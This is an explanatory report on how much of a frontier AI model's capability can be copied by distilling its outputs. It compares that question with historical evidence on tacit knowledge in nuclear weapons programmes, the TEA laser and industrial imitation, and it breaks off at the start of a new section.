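# How much of a frontier AI capability can be copied from a model's outputs alone

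## What users see of a frontier model and what its developer keeps

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given date. The companies that develop these models mostly sell answers from them, not the models themselves. A customer's question goes to the developer's computers, which run the model and send back an answer. The developer keeps the weights, the billions of numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone who has them can run the model without the developer and alter it. The customer keeps the answers, and a customer who also builds AI models can use them as training material. This is called distillation, and the model that gives the answers is the teacher, while the model that trains on them is the student. The student gains some of the teacher's capabilities this way. The rest depend on the weights, the data behind them or the know-how of the teacher's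 developers. How much of a given capability can be copied from answers matters to competitors and to anyone trying to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading.

One such case came up in court in Oakland, California, on 30 April 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. OpenAI's lawyer asked Musk whether xAI, the rival AI company he founded, had ever distilled OpenAI's technology. Musk answered that AI companies generally distil one another. Asked whether that meant yes, he said, "Partly." Nathan Lambert, who helped build the open Olmo models at the research institute Ai2, quotes the exchange in Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, and Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026) treated it as an admission. Musk described the practice more mildly, as "standard practice to use other AIs to validate your AI", according to Emirates 24/7's *Key takeaways from Musk's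 testimony at OpenAI trial*. None of this requires OpenAI's weights. The testimony doesn't show how much xAI's models gained, because "partly" could cover a few thousand graded answers or a large share of a training set.

### How a frontier model is made

The leading companies publish little about their training, so the stages are easiest to follow in a model whose makers released nearly everything. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report from a team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents six such models. The largest has about 375 billion weights and is much less capable than the best closed models. In a test of finding mistakes in mathematics papers, it found 36% of the known issues, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found 77%. Closed laboratories may well do things at each stage that the K2 team does not, but the broad stages are common to the field.

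The first stage, pre-training, adjusts the model's weights to better predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and scientific writing. It takes most of the compute (processing power) and gives the model most of its knowledge and its general command of language. The result is a base model, which continues text but has little practice in doing what a user asks. The K2 team then trained the model on another 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material, including long documents and records of AI agents at work.

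Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model to imitate example answers. According to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide to language models for researchers, it "teaches models to recognize and respond to instructions". The model also learns formats, habits and ready responses to familiar situations. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks without example answers to imitate, a scorer rates each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The scorer, which the developer keeps private, may be a program that checks whether the task succeeded, or a reward model, a separate network trained on thousands of ranked comparisons between answers. In this way, the model can learn strategies that nobody demonstrated.

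Developers usually fine-tune a model before applying reinforcement learning, and the fully open model in the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) was trained in that order. The K2 team applied reinforcement learning first for its largest model, and tested the model after each stage on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out in a live computer terminal. The model passed 37.8% of attempts before either stage, 46.1% after reinforcement learning and 70.2% after fine-tuning.

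Part of the second jump came from breaking one habit. Earlier versions of the model tended to send interrupt commands repeatedly when the terminal showed no change. These loops occurred in 12.9% of attempts before reinforcement learning, 11.6% after it, and less than 1% after fine-tuning. In the fine-tuning examples, the agent waited in 70.1% of the turns where the screen had not changed, whereas it never waited in the 446 such turns in the comparable earlier training data. The examples came mainly from two other laboratories' models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3, so the stage with the larger gain was itself distillation in the present-day sense. The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of fine-tuning, because the reinforcement learning had not included tasks of this kind and fine-tuning also taught the model the reply format that the test requires. The model had also already been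 trained on 17 trillion tokens before this stage.

### From answers to weights

Users can have different degrees of access to a finished model. A user who sees only its answers learns little about how it reached them. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) describes the model as a black box to a distiller with this level of access. Answers to some tasks reveal more than others, though, since a long program or a full proof shows much of its method.

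A reasoning trace, the step-by-step text that a model writes before its answer, reveals more because it contains the intermediate steps, wrong turns and checks, all of which a student can imitate. Developers have been restricting access to these traces. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 returned its full thinking to customers. For the Claude 4 models, according to Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, a second model summarizes the thinking, and customers who need the full text have to ask the sales team. Anthropic gave "preventing misuse" as a reason. With Claude 5 and later models, Anthropic omits the thinking unless the customer opts in, and even then sends only a summary. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an association of frontier developers, describes such concealment as typical and the traces as a prime target for distillers. Experiments that used full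 traces, from an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) or an older closed one, therefore reflect better access than most customers of a closed model have in late 2026.

The next kind of output is the record of a model's actions with tools. A model working as an agent issues a command, receives the result and tries again, sometimes for dozens of turns, and the record shows each decision in its setting. Such records can include habits that a final answer leaves out, like the waiting habit that the K2 team's model picked up. Developers decide what to show when the tools run on their own servers, but customers can see every command when the tools run on their own computers. Sokhansanj sees no evidence that distillers have obtained full non-public traces of either kind, while Lambert, in Interconnects, describes documented efforts to extract extra reasoning data.

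Word probabilities reveal even more. Before each token, a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and then picks one. The vocabulary has about 250,000 tokens in most of the K2 team's models. The probabilities show which alternatives came close at each step, information that the answer alone doesn't contain.

Whoever holds the weights has all the other levels too, since anyone who can run the model can read its traces and probabilities. They can also retrain the model, which no amount of output makes possible. The weights of the largest K2-Horizon model take up 758 gigabytes. The middle levels are only loosely ordered by how useful they are to a student model. For a capability that involves long work with tools, a thousand good session records may well be more useful than the probabilities for a million routine sentences.

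### What even the weights leave out

Weights are the product of training but contain no readable record of it. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked the documentation of 41 model releases against 24 criteria for disclosure about pre-training. Releases that offered the weights but few other materials met 5.19 criteria on average, while releases meant to be reproducible met 16.07. That gap is partly a result of how the paper sorted releases into the two groups. It is more telling that none of the 27 open-weight releases gave access to its training code or disclosed enough for outsiders to replicate its data. Some developers have also become less specific over time. Meta's first Llama report named its data sources and their proportions, but its later reports have no equivalent breakdown. The paper also cites work that recovered individual training examples from a model's answers,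 but these scattered examples fall far short of the full corpus.

Failed experiments and staff judgement leave even fewer traces. The K2 team published 21.6 terabytes of training data, 17 code repositories and the logs of 58 training runs, and its report also describes choices that nobody could infer from the final weights. When the team applied its mathematics recipe for reinforcement learning to the smallest model, the variety in the model's outputs collapsed, so the team switched to alternating rounds of mathematics and coding. For the next two models, with about 4 and 7 billion weights, the team found that a coding specialist did better when it started from a version already trained on mathematics. A rival with the weights would benefit from such choices in that model but would have to rediscover them to build the next one.

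Some of this judgement is tacit knowledge, which people gain by doing and have not written down. It moves with them when they change jobs, so limits on a model's outputs do not stop it from spreading. The same two companies have also fought over this route. xAI accused OpenAI of stealing its trade secrets, but a federal judge dismissed the suit on 15 June 2026 after finding, among other things, that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced a former xAI engineer to misappropriate them (The Straits Times, *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI*, 2026).

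### What distillation means

The term "distillation" began with a narrow technical sense. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) wanted to compress a large, slow network, or a group of them, into a small, fast one. They argued that people tend to identify a network's knowledge with its weights, which makes it hard to see how that knowledge could move to a network of another shape. They proposed treating knowledge as a mapping from inputs to outputs, which a student network can learn without sharing any of its teacher's weights.

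Their student learned to match the teacher's probabilities for all possible answers, because the wrong answers carry information too. An image classifier may give a picture of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that chance is still many times larger than the chance of its being a carrot. Ratios like this show how the teacher generalises. Left alone, many of these probabilities are too small to influence the student's training, so Hinton and his co-authors raised what they call the temperature, *T*. If *z*ᵢ is the network's raw score for option *i*, then its probability is

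*q*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

At *T* = 1 the distribution is the model's ordinary output. A higher *T* flattens it, giving more probability to plausible wrong answers. The student trains at the same high temperature and afterwards runs at *T* = 1.

On a standard test of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one with ordinary training made 146. When the small network was also trained to match the large network's probabilities, it made 74 errors, which eliminated 72 of its 79 extra errors. The researchers then removed every 3 from the small network's training examples. It still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, but only after they corrected its tendency to predict that digit too rarely, and they tuned that correction on the test itself. In speech recognition, a single model trained to match the combined outputs of ten models kept more than 80%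 of their accuracy gain over one ordinary model.

These figures are close to a best case, because Hinton and colleagues owned the teacher, could read every probability and had the original training data. Even so, they mention other work on speech in which the student closed only 28% of the gap. A customer of a closed model has none of those advantages, and a frontier model's mapping from inputs to outputs is vastly larger than a digit reader's.

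The term "distillation" has since broadened. With a closed language model, the distiller usually works from generated text, which consists of prompts paired with the teacher's answers and, where available, traces. Sokhansanj also includes using a frontier model as a judge to score a student's attempts during reinforcement learning. Lambert describes a case that is harder to classify. A developer uses a GPT model to make examples for a small model that converts PDF files to text, uses the small model to produce a large body of data, and trains a third model from scratch on that data. It is unclear whether the third model is "distilled from GPT", and Musk's "validate" could mean almost any of these practices. For closed models, the relevant sense is the broad one, training one model on another's outputs, because the narrow sense requires probabilities that customers rarely see in full.

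Much distillation is routine and supported by the teacher model's owner. OpenAI's *Model Distillation in the API* (2024) announced a service that stores the answers of larger models such as GPT-4o and uses them to fine-tune a cheaper one, GPT-4o mini, for a customer's task. Distillation is unauthorised when it breaks the teacher's terms of use or access rules. Providers generally forbid customers from using outputs to build competing language models, but according to Lambert in Interconnects, they rarely enforced this before the recent accusations against Chinese laboratories.

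### Using a capability and copying it

OpenAI's service is a borderline case because GPT-4o mini takes on some of GPT-4o's skill at a task, but the customer still reaches that skill through OpenAI, which keeps the weights of both models. People who use a capability through a service depend for every answer on the provider, which sets the price and can refuse requests, log them, change the model or close the account. A copy sits in weights that the copier controls, so it keeps working after the account is closed. It may also lack the original model's safeguards, which is the Frontier Model Forum's main worry.

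A practical way to distinguish copying a capability from using it is to cut off the student's access to the teacher and give it new tasks. The tasks must be new because the student could answer old ones from stored outputs. A customer who saves a program the model wrote can keep running it, but has not gained the ability to write another. For some harmful purposes a single program might be enough, in which case using the model is dangerous even if nothing is copied.

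To judge how much of any one capability can be copied, this report starts with older evidence of what nuclear weapons programmes and industrial firms could reproduce from plans and products, and what it cost them. It then sets a standard for what counts as a copy and reviews published experiments on which skills student models acquire, what they lose or pick up unnoticed, and what the copier has to supply. The remaining sections cover the disputed cases of 2025 and 2026, the dangerous capabilities, and the controls that might contain them.

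## What nuclear weapons programmes could and could not copy from plans

Nuclear weapons programmes provide some of the best evidence on how much a written design helps a copier, because several of them began with one. The Soviet Union had a spy's description of the American bomb, Britain had scientists who had helped to build it, and Pakistan reportedly had a Chinese design. All three still needed years to make a weapon of their own. Much of that time went into finding uranium and building the plants to process it, which they would have had to do however good the design was. The rest went into learning to do things that the design described badly or not at all. The time spent on this learning is harder to measure, but it matters more for judging what a rival can do with copied information.

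### Knowledge that documents leave out

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who had emigrated to Britain, introduced the idea of tacit knowledge in the mid-twentieth century, remarking that "we can know more than we can tell". Dennis explains in *The Less Apparent Component*, an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, that Polanyi had a political motive. He opposed state planning of science and argued that a state could never possess such personal knowledge. Historians and sociologists of science adopted the concept without relying on his politics. One of Dennis's examples is the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator that Ernest Lawrence invented at Berkeley. Lawrence's group published many papers about it, but other laboratories often failed to build one until they hired one of his students.

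MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, distinguish explicit from tacit knowledge. Explicit knowledge can be put into words or symbols, so a document or computer file can carry it. Tacit knowledge has to be learned from other people or rebuilt by trial and error. If weapons design depends on tacit knowledge, a pause of about two generations would leave nobody who had it. Later builders with the complete archives would have to reinvent much of the work, and the weapons would have been uninvented in an "important (though qualified) sense". The same argument implies that a foreign rival with the complete archives would face much of the same work. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, counts the erosion of tacit knowledge as one part of dismantling a weapons complex for good, alongside its materials and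 institutions.

MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* reprints the study with its evidence, which begins at Los Alamos, the American wartime weapons laboratory. By early 1943 the physics and the basic idea of the bomb were mostly in place. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's future director, had guessed that about six physicists could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory had room for 38 scientists and assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later it had a technical staff of about 3,000. Some were there because the laboratory had taken on purifying plutonium, but many worked on practical problems that the physicists had expected to be simple. This shows that knowing the physics was not enough, though it doesn't show that the missing knowledge was tacit. MacKenzie and Spinardi admit that ordinary written knowledge from metallurgy and engineering might have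 filled the gap.

They also interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of American weapons laboratories. By the late 1980s the designers had computer programs of up to a million lines, but they still had to judge when to trust them. A prediction within 25% of the measured explosive yield was "pretty good". A new designer took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully, and the country had only some fifty to seventy good ones. One designer tried to put everything he knew into a classified textbook but failed because the subject was "too dynamic".

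These interviewees had an interest in claiming that no computer could replace experience, because the claim was an argument against a ban on nuclear testing, which was then under discussion. MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that laboratory staff who favoured a ban did not deny the role of judgement either, and that the computing specialists never claimed their programs were sufficient. A more serious limitation is that nearly all the interviewees had worked on sophisticated weapons, designed close to the point where they would stop working. Simpler, heavier designs leave more room for error. The interviews are therefore better evidence about what it takes to stay at the frontier than about how hard it is to build a first, crude weapon.

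### Programmes that started with a design

The spread of the bomb tests the argument more directly. MacKenzie and Spinardi give these dates for the first five countries to test one.

| Programme | Start | First test | Design to copy | Close contact with experienced designers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | No | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | Yes | No |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | Yes | Yes |
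| France | 1955 | 1960 | None known | No |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | None known | No |

These dates are weak evidence of how much a design helps. France had no design and took as long as Britain, which suggests that a design is worth little, but the countries differed in wealth, urgency and industry, and each had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium as well as design a weapon. MacKenzie and Spinardi note these differences and reject any conclusion of the form "it takes so many years to design a bomb". The individual cases are more informative than the total times.

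Mackenzie and Spinardi recount in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist with the British team at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the bomb in June 1945. The Soviet designers, led by Yuli Khariton, were already working on their own version but decided that a copy would be safer. Khariton judged that Fuchs's information "did not lessen substantially the volume of experimental work". When he requested 70 people for the new design centre, he was asked why he needed so many, but he ended up needing many times that number. Engineering was the hardest part because the scientists knew little about complex production, and in 1948 the project brought in an experienced mechanical engineer to take charge of it.

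The shortage of materials was at least as serious. The historian David Holloway, in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), says that in August 1945 the Soviet Union did not know where it would get its uranium. By 1951, according to official figures, the project involved over 600,000 people. About half of them were mining or prospecting for uranium, and over 200,000 more worked in construction. Only about 100,000 worked in the weapons laboratory, the enrichment plants and the plutonium works. The project was probably larger by then than at the first test two years earlier, but the figures give an idea of the proportions.

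History Today's *Catching Fuchs* reports a recent estimate that Fuchs saved the Soviet project six months to two years. In November 1950, Gordon Dean, chairman of the United States Atomic Energy Commission, put the saving at one to two years, according to the newspaper report *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. Khariton and a colleague found a hundred tons of uranium oxide in a German town in 1945, and Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific leader, reportedly said the find saved a year on the first experimental reactor. A year saved on the reactor may not have been a year saved on the bomb, but these rough figures suggest that the uranium helped the project about as much as a detailed description of a working weapon did.

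Wellerstein (2015), in *Why spy?*, doubts that anyone can quantify the time saved, because the Soviet scientists independently repeated all the work. They did not entirely trust what the spies sent. Holloway describes how Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the intelligence services and later the bomb project, suspected that early reports were disinformation. Some of the repeated work therefore served to check documents that might have been wrong or planted, and a team with every necessary skill would have had to do it too. MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument does not account for this, so the Soviet case is weaker evidence that the scientists lacked necessary skills than it first appears.

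Fuchs's information was most useful for narrowing the search. Soviet scientists said in the 1990s that it had kept them from pursuing approaches that would have failed, but had left them many questions to answer. A New York Review of Books review of Holloway's history describes Kurchatov's strategy after receiving Fuchs's information as following the same route as the Americans. Anyone who read the newspapers in August 1945 also knew that a bomb could work. Looking back on its failure to foresee the Soviet test, the CIA called that certainty an "incalculable advantage".

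Britain had more than documents to work from, because over twenty of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos, some in central roles, before a 1946 American law ended the collaboration. Their written records had stayed behind, so they compiled "a working manual" from memory, hoping to avoid "all the laborious Los Alamos work". They could list the bomb's components and explain its principle clearly, but they knew less about how to make the parts, because even twenty people had not taken part in everything the laboratory did. Their knowledge of plutonium metallurgy, for example, was "sketchy". In 1944 the planners had expected a post-war atomic research establishment to need fewer than 400 staff. By the start of 1952 the programme had over 5,000 non-industrial staff, with more than 1,000 of them on weapons.

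Missing skill explains only part of this. Other government bodies were reluctant to release skilled people, and Britain had less to spend on producing fissile material, the plutonium or enriched uranium that a bomb needs. The team also had to repeat experiments because the detailed results were still at Los Alamos. Those results were explicit knowledge, which a fuller set of papers would have supplied. The final weapon was also not an exact copy. In 1950 the British altered the design because they thought it unsafe for a bomber to take off with a complete weapon on board. A further change in 1951 made the weapon more complicated to build. At least the first change came from a different safety requirement rather than a lack of skill.

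The early history of the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California comes closer to isolating the effect of skill. The American government founded it in 1952 as a second weapons laboratory, and it could draw on the national stock of fissile material. Staff with the right clearance could read the diagrams and data from Los Alamos. Its first two tests, in the spring of 1953, failed, and the first did not bring down the tower that held the device. Its first hydrogen bomb test, a year later, produced less than a tenth of the expected yield. Livermore had no success until March 1955, two and a half years after it opened.

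Dennis treats Livermore's failures as an excellent example of what happens without tacit knowledge, and a shortage of material or documents cannot explain them. But Livermore had deliberately chosen not to copy Los Alamos and was trying new materials and techniques. Its record is evidence that written knowledge of existing weapons did not enable a new group to judge which changes to them would work. Someone who wanted only to reproduce an existing weapon would have needed less of that judgement. The foreign programmes all seem to have succeeded at their first test, including the French and Chinese, who had no known design to copy. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that these successes count against a strong version of their view.

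Pakistan might be the clearest case of all if the evidence were stronger. American officials have said that China gave Pakistan the detailed design of a bomb that China had tested in 1966. One official said that the Pakistanis still took several years to master a central part of it, and another reportedly remarked that a cook with a recipe may not "make a cake on the first try". According to press reports that Dennis cites, China also supplied enough enriched uranium for two bombs in 1982. If both accounts are true, Pakistan had a proven design and some material, so most of the remaining delay must have come from skill and manufacturing. Dennis concludes that the gift hardly sped up the programme. But the evidence consists of officials' statements and news reports about a secret programme, and even the programme's starting date is uncertain.

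People transferred knowledge more dependably than plans did. Pakistan apparently learned uranium enrichment through A. Q. Khan, who had worked at the European enrichment company Urenco. In *Learning to build the bomb*, Carrigan (2007) finds that successful nuclear states almost never recruited foreigners for significant work. They sent their own scientists abroad, often under civilian energy programmes, and brought them home. Five heads of South African laboratories trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. The training was mostly in peaceful technology, but it also taught skills that a weapons programme could use.

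### How far public knowledge could go

In the spring of 1964, the Livermore laboratory asked two young physicists, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a credible nuclear weapon using only unclassified sources (National Security Archive, 2025). Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The managers called the project the Nth Country Experiment, after the worry about which country would be next to get the bomb. The target was a weapon that would "give a small nation a significant effect on their foreign relations", according to records quoted in Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*. The physicists could communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody could give away an answer through a facial expression.

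The work took three years instead of the one the managers had planned. James Frank, a veteran Livermore designer, eventually told Dobson and Selden that their weapon would have made "a pretty impressive bang". The yield would have been of the same order as Hiroshima's.

This is strong evidence that people can design a bomb without learning from an experienced designer. It also lowers the value of a stolen design. According to the physicists' report, the work took about three person-years, so a blueprint would have saved a similar team roughly that much design work and the worry that its answer might be wrong. That is very little work compared with what the British weapons staff of 1,000 people did.

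The three men, though, were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs, had the laboratory's computers, and could read two decades of literature that had not existed in 1943. Frank did not think that just any three physicists could have done it. More importantly, nobody built the weapon, so the experiment leaves out the practical work that took up so much of the Soviet and British teams' time. The report assumed that the imaginary country would have explosives plants, workshops and testing facilities. It identified plutonium production as the main expense, and the reactor and processing plants would have cost around $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run. Frank said that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts but that most technical people would consider the transfer of understanding "much more difficult".

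R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear scientist at MIT, has challenged the other half of the barrier, the production of material. His paper *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) studies the gas centrifuge, a machine that enriches uranium. It concludes that nearly all states could build the basic type developed in the 1960s without foreign help or controlled imports. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports his count of 14 countries that acquired centrifuges with "a minimum of technical and human resources". In a passage included in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025), Kemp compares the wartime plant at Oak Ridge, which employed some 12,000 people at its peak, with a centrifuge plant that a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build.

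If Kemp is right, neither secret plans nor experienced foreigners were essential for this technology. Tacit knowledge may still have mattered in his history, provided that small teams could acquire it themselves with fairly little time and money. Carrigan describes how Iran, which had plenty of information about centrifuges, lost a significant number of them before its engineers traced the fault to the way technicians handled the parts. This probably also set the programme back by weeks. A team can run a centrifuge, watch it fail and try again, whereas a full nuclear test is rare, expensive and hard to hide. How much a lack of skill holds a programme back therefore depends a great deal on how easily it can make another attempt. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp says that a state must still know how to run a research and development programme, which remains difficult. He thinks that Libya,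 and possibly Iraq, fell short on this because of their political and bureaucratic institutions.

### Skill built into equipment

Benjamin Sims, a sociologist at Los Alamos, objects to treating tacit knowledge as a fixed thing that a country has or lacks. The history of laboratory equipment supports him. Dennis's best example is the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), a method of copying DNA. At first, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make the reaction work. Over time the method became standard and suppliers built it into a machine. A laboratory can now buy the machine and train its staff to use it, even if none of them has worked with the inventor. MacKenzie and Spinardi also accept that which skills are tacit changes as people systematise them and build them into machines, so they warn against simply assuming that what was true in the 1940s is true now.

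They use Iraq to test how far equipment can replace skill. Inspectors examined its programme closely after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had money, a large technical workforce and ample computing power. It had searched the open literature thoroughly and bought much of the specialised equipment it needed from Western companies. After about fifteen years it still had no weapon, and one assessment called its lack of skilled personnel its "nuclear Achilles heel". Here too, a shortage of material makes it harder to tell how much the lack of skill mattered. An Israeli air raid in 1981 disabled the reactor that Iraq may have intended as its source of plutonium, which left it with the harder task of enriching uranium. Still, Iraq needed people who could operate the machines it had bought and make them work together.

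A frontier model sold as a service resembles the PCR machine because customers can use a skill they do not have. Distillation has no close counterpart in the nuclear history. A model's outputs are samples of the work itself, rather than a description of an object like a blueprint, and a developer can collect them by the thousand. Like an apprentice, a student model can pick up habits from these samples that nobody has put into words, as the K2 team's model did when it learned to wait for a slow terminal. A model's unwritten skills may therefore pass to a copier more easily than a bomb designer's did. This does not apply to the skills of the people who trained the model, because its answers do not demonstrate them.

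### Slower, costlier and more prone to failure

Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge will probably not stop a weapons programme, but will make it fail more often in its early stages, cost more and take longer. The record mostly supports him on cost. In both Britain and the Soviet Union, people who had the design expected to need a small fraction of the staff they eventually used, although missing skill does not account for all the extra staff.

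The length of the delay is much less certain. Livermore's two and a half years are the closest thing to a measurement, since the laboratory had both documents and material, but its choice of new designs inflates the figure. The Soviet and British programmes took four and five years in total, including the time spent producing plutonium, so missing skill alone can hardly have delayed them by a decade. The evidence on failure is mixed, since Livermore's tests and Iran's centrifuges fit Dennis's description but the first tests abroad do not. Those programmes may have had failures earlier, in component trials. The British team was still solving serious problems in its final year.

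His claim that programmes rarely stop is the most open to doubt, because most of the well-documented cases are countries that succeeded. Libya is a partial counterexample. Khan apparently promised it a complete system for producing weapons, but Dennis doubts that anyone there could have used it. Delay can also lead to failure if another event ends the programme first, as the war did in Iraq. Wellerstein attributes similar reasoning to the better-informed American generals of the 1940s, who valued secrecy because it made a rival's bomb more expensive and delayed it, though they did not expect to keep the bomb from other countries for ever.

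The skill a state needs also depends on the standard it sets, and a reliable arsenal would require far more skill than a single explosion. MacKenzie and Spinardi cannot rule out that someone willing to take short cuts could assemble a crude device fairly quickly, and they say South Africa's programme did so to some extent.

Any delay from a lack of skill seems to have affected mainly the first weapon. Of the four countries that followed the United States from atomic to hydrogen bombs, three made the step faster than the Americans had. China, for example, took about nine years to test its first atomic bomb and only three more to test a hydrogen bomb. MacKenzie and Spinardi suggest that tacit knowledge matters less for the hydrogen bomb, and each follower also knew that the step was possible. But by then these countries had experienced designers too.

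## What industrial technology transfer says about the cost of copying

Nearly every nuclear programme that lacked skill also lacked uranium or plutonium, so it is hard to say how much the missing skill alone held them back. Ordinary industry offers clearer cases, because a laboratory building a laser from parts it can buy, or a chemical company trying to match a rival's product, doesn't also have to obtain scarce materials. Researchers can also ask both sides what the copying took. The figures don't carry over directly to AI models, but they show which features of a capability make it cheap or expensive to copy.

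### A laser that nobody built from papers

In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a new gas laser, the TEA ("transversely excited atmospheric") laser. Laboratories around the world were trying to get more power from gas lasers by raising the pressure, but at high pressure the electric discharge that drives the laser tends to collapse into an arc. The Canadians avoided this by using pulses too short for an arc to form and sending the discharge across the laser's axis instead of along it. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and any laser laboratory would already have had much of it. Someone who had built a TEA laser before could build the simpler version in a few days.

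Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, studied how the TEA laser spread to Britain. In the summer of 1971 he found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and interviewed their staff in depth. He later interviewed staff at the North American laboratories where the technique originated. The laser suited the study because anyone could tell whether a laboratory had learned to make one.

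Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried, even with internal reports and unpublished drafts. Every laboratory that succeeded had been in contact with one that already had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or people who moved between them. Four of the twelve transfers he traced involved someone moving between laboratories. Learning from a middleman worked only if he had built the laser himself. Collins twice heard of failed attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never made one.

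Some of this was ordinary secrecy. A member of the Canadian laboratory said that a published article always contains enough to prove the result but "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Hosts often answered visitors' questions without volunteering anything, so visitors didn't learn what they didn't know to ask about. To that extent, fuller papers would have helped. A later article gave scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, but an American laboratory that set out to follow it still began by telephoning the authors to check the tolerances. After the call, the laboratory decided to make the electrodes from a different material.

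Secrecy can't explain the rest, because the laboratories with working lasers did not fully understand them either. One of the Canadians realised only from previous experience that another laboratory's success depended on its transformer's inductance (opposition to sudden changes in current), which everyone had thought insignificant. Collins gave Physics Today a similar example. Someone who had visited a working laser would build a metal frame to hold a heavy capacitor close to the top electrode. Someone with only the circuit diagram would naturally stand the capacitor on the bench, and the longer lead would have too much inductance for the laser to work.

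Laboratories also spent effort on details that didn't matter. One British laboratory received the equations for an exact electrode shape, got the impression that the machining had to be very precise, and found the job impossible. Another British laboratory filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimates that co-operation between the British laboratories could have saved perhaps six months on this one part, as well as £2,000, which is as much as the equipment for a whole laser might cost.

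His evidence comes from a handful of laboratories, and he accepts that it shows the role of unwritten skill unusually clearly because the field was new and experimental. He also doesn't claim that it was impossible to build the laser without contact. A British government laboratory and a French one were at most six months behind the Canadians on the more advanced version, so a group with enough expertise could get close by itself. Another British laboratory tried and failed, then bought a finished laser from a Canadian manufacturer.

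### What imitators paid

Mansfield (1984), in *R&D and Innovation*, summarises his 1981 study with Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner. Firms in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries gave them figures for the cost and time of legally imitating 48 new products. On average, imitation cost about 65% as much as the original innovation and took about 70% as long. The cost included applied research, a prototype or pilot plant, factory equipment, the start of manufacturing and marketing, and inventing around any patent. The time ran from the start of the imitator's research to the product's launch.

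The overall saving looks small because the total includes a factory and a launch, which an imitator has to pay for even if it can buy the finished product and take it apart. Suppose research made up half of the innovator's costs and the imitator avoided 70% of it. The imitator would still pay 50% for everything else and 15% for the remaining research, or 65% in all. Those proportions are invented, but Mansfield did find that federal drug regulation and the share of costs going to research each explained part of the large variation between products. An imitator can therefore save a lot on knowledge even when the overall saving is small, because many of the other costs have little to do with knowledge.

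Patents made less difference than Mansfield expected. The firms estimated that patents raised the cost of imitation by less than 20% for 23 of 33 products, but at least doubled it for six. Competitors imitated about 60% of the patented innovations within four years. *Innovation Versus Imitation* (1991), a study of Swiss firms, also found that patents tend to make copying slower and more expensive.

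Firms were more protective of their processes than of their products. Seven large chemical companies told Mansfield's team how they expected to use their research abroad in the first five years. They expected foreign subsidiaries to be the main channel for 72% of projects on entirely new products, but exports to be the main channel for 83% of projects on entirely new processes, which would keep the process itself at home. Firms thought a process would be harder to control once it went abroad, and that illegal imitation by foreign companies would be hard to detect. A frontier developer that sells a model's outputs but keeps its weights and training methods private has made a similar choice.

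Transferring know-how is expensive even when its owner wants the transfer to succeed. In *Technology transfer by multinational firms*, Teece (1977) measured this cost as the value of the resources a company uses to move a manufacturing technology from a plant in one country to a plant in another. Secrecy should explain little of the cost, since a company has no reason to hide things from a plant it is trying to start. In *Time-Cost Tradeoffs*, a study of twenty projects to set up factories abroad with American technology, Teece (1977) found that faster transfers cost more, and that speed was most expensive when nobody had yet used the technology commercially. If the same holds for imitators, those in a fast-moving field have to choose between paying extra to copy the newest technology and waiting to copy something older.

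Zander and Kogut (1995), in *Knowledge and the Speed of the Transfer and Imitation of Organizational Capabilities*, offer a reason why outsiders find copying harder than a company's own plants do. They describe a firm as a social community whose members share working relationships and ways of expressing what they know, so an outsider can receive the same instructions and understand less of them. Writing knowledge down helps a firm move quickly, which gives it an advantage over competitors. But in their account, that advantage also leads firms to adopt ways of working that don't suit every market.

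### A material that its own makers had to relearn

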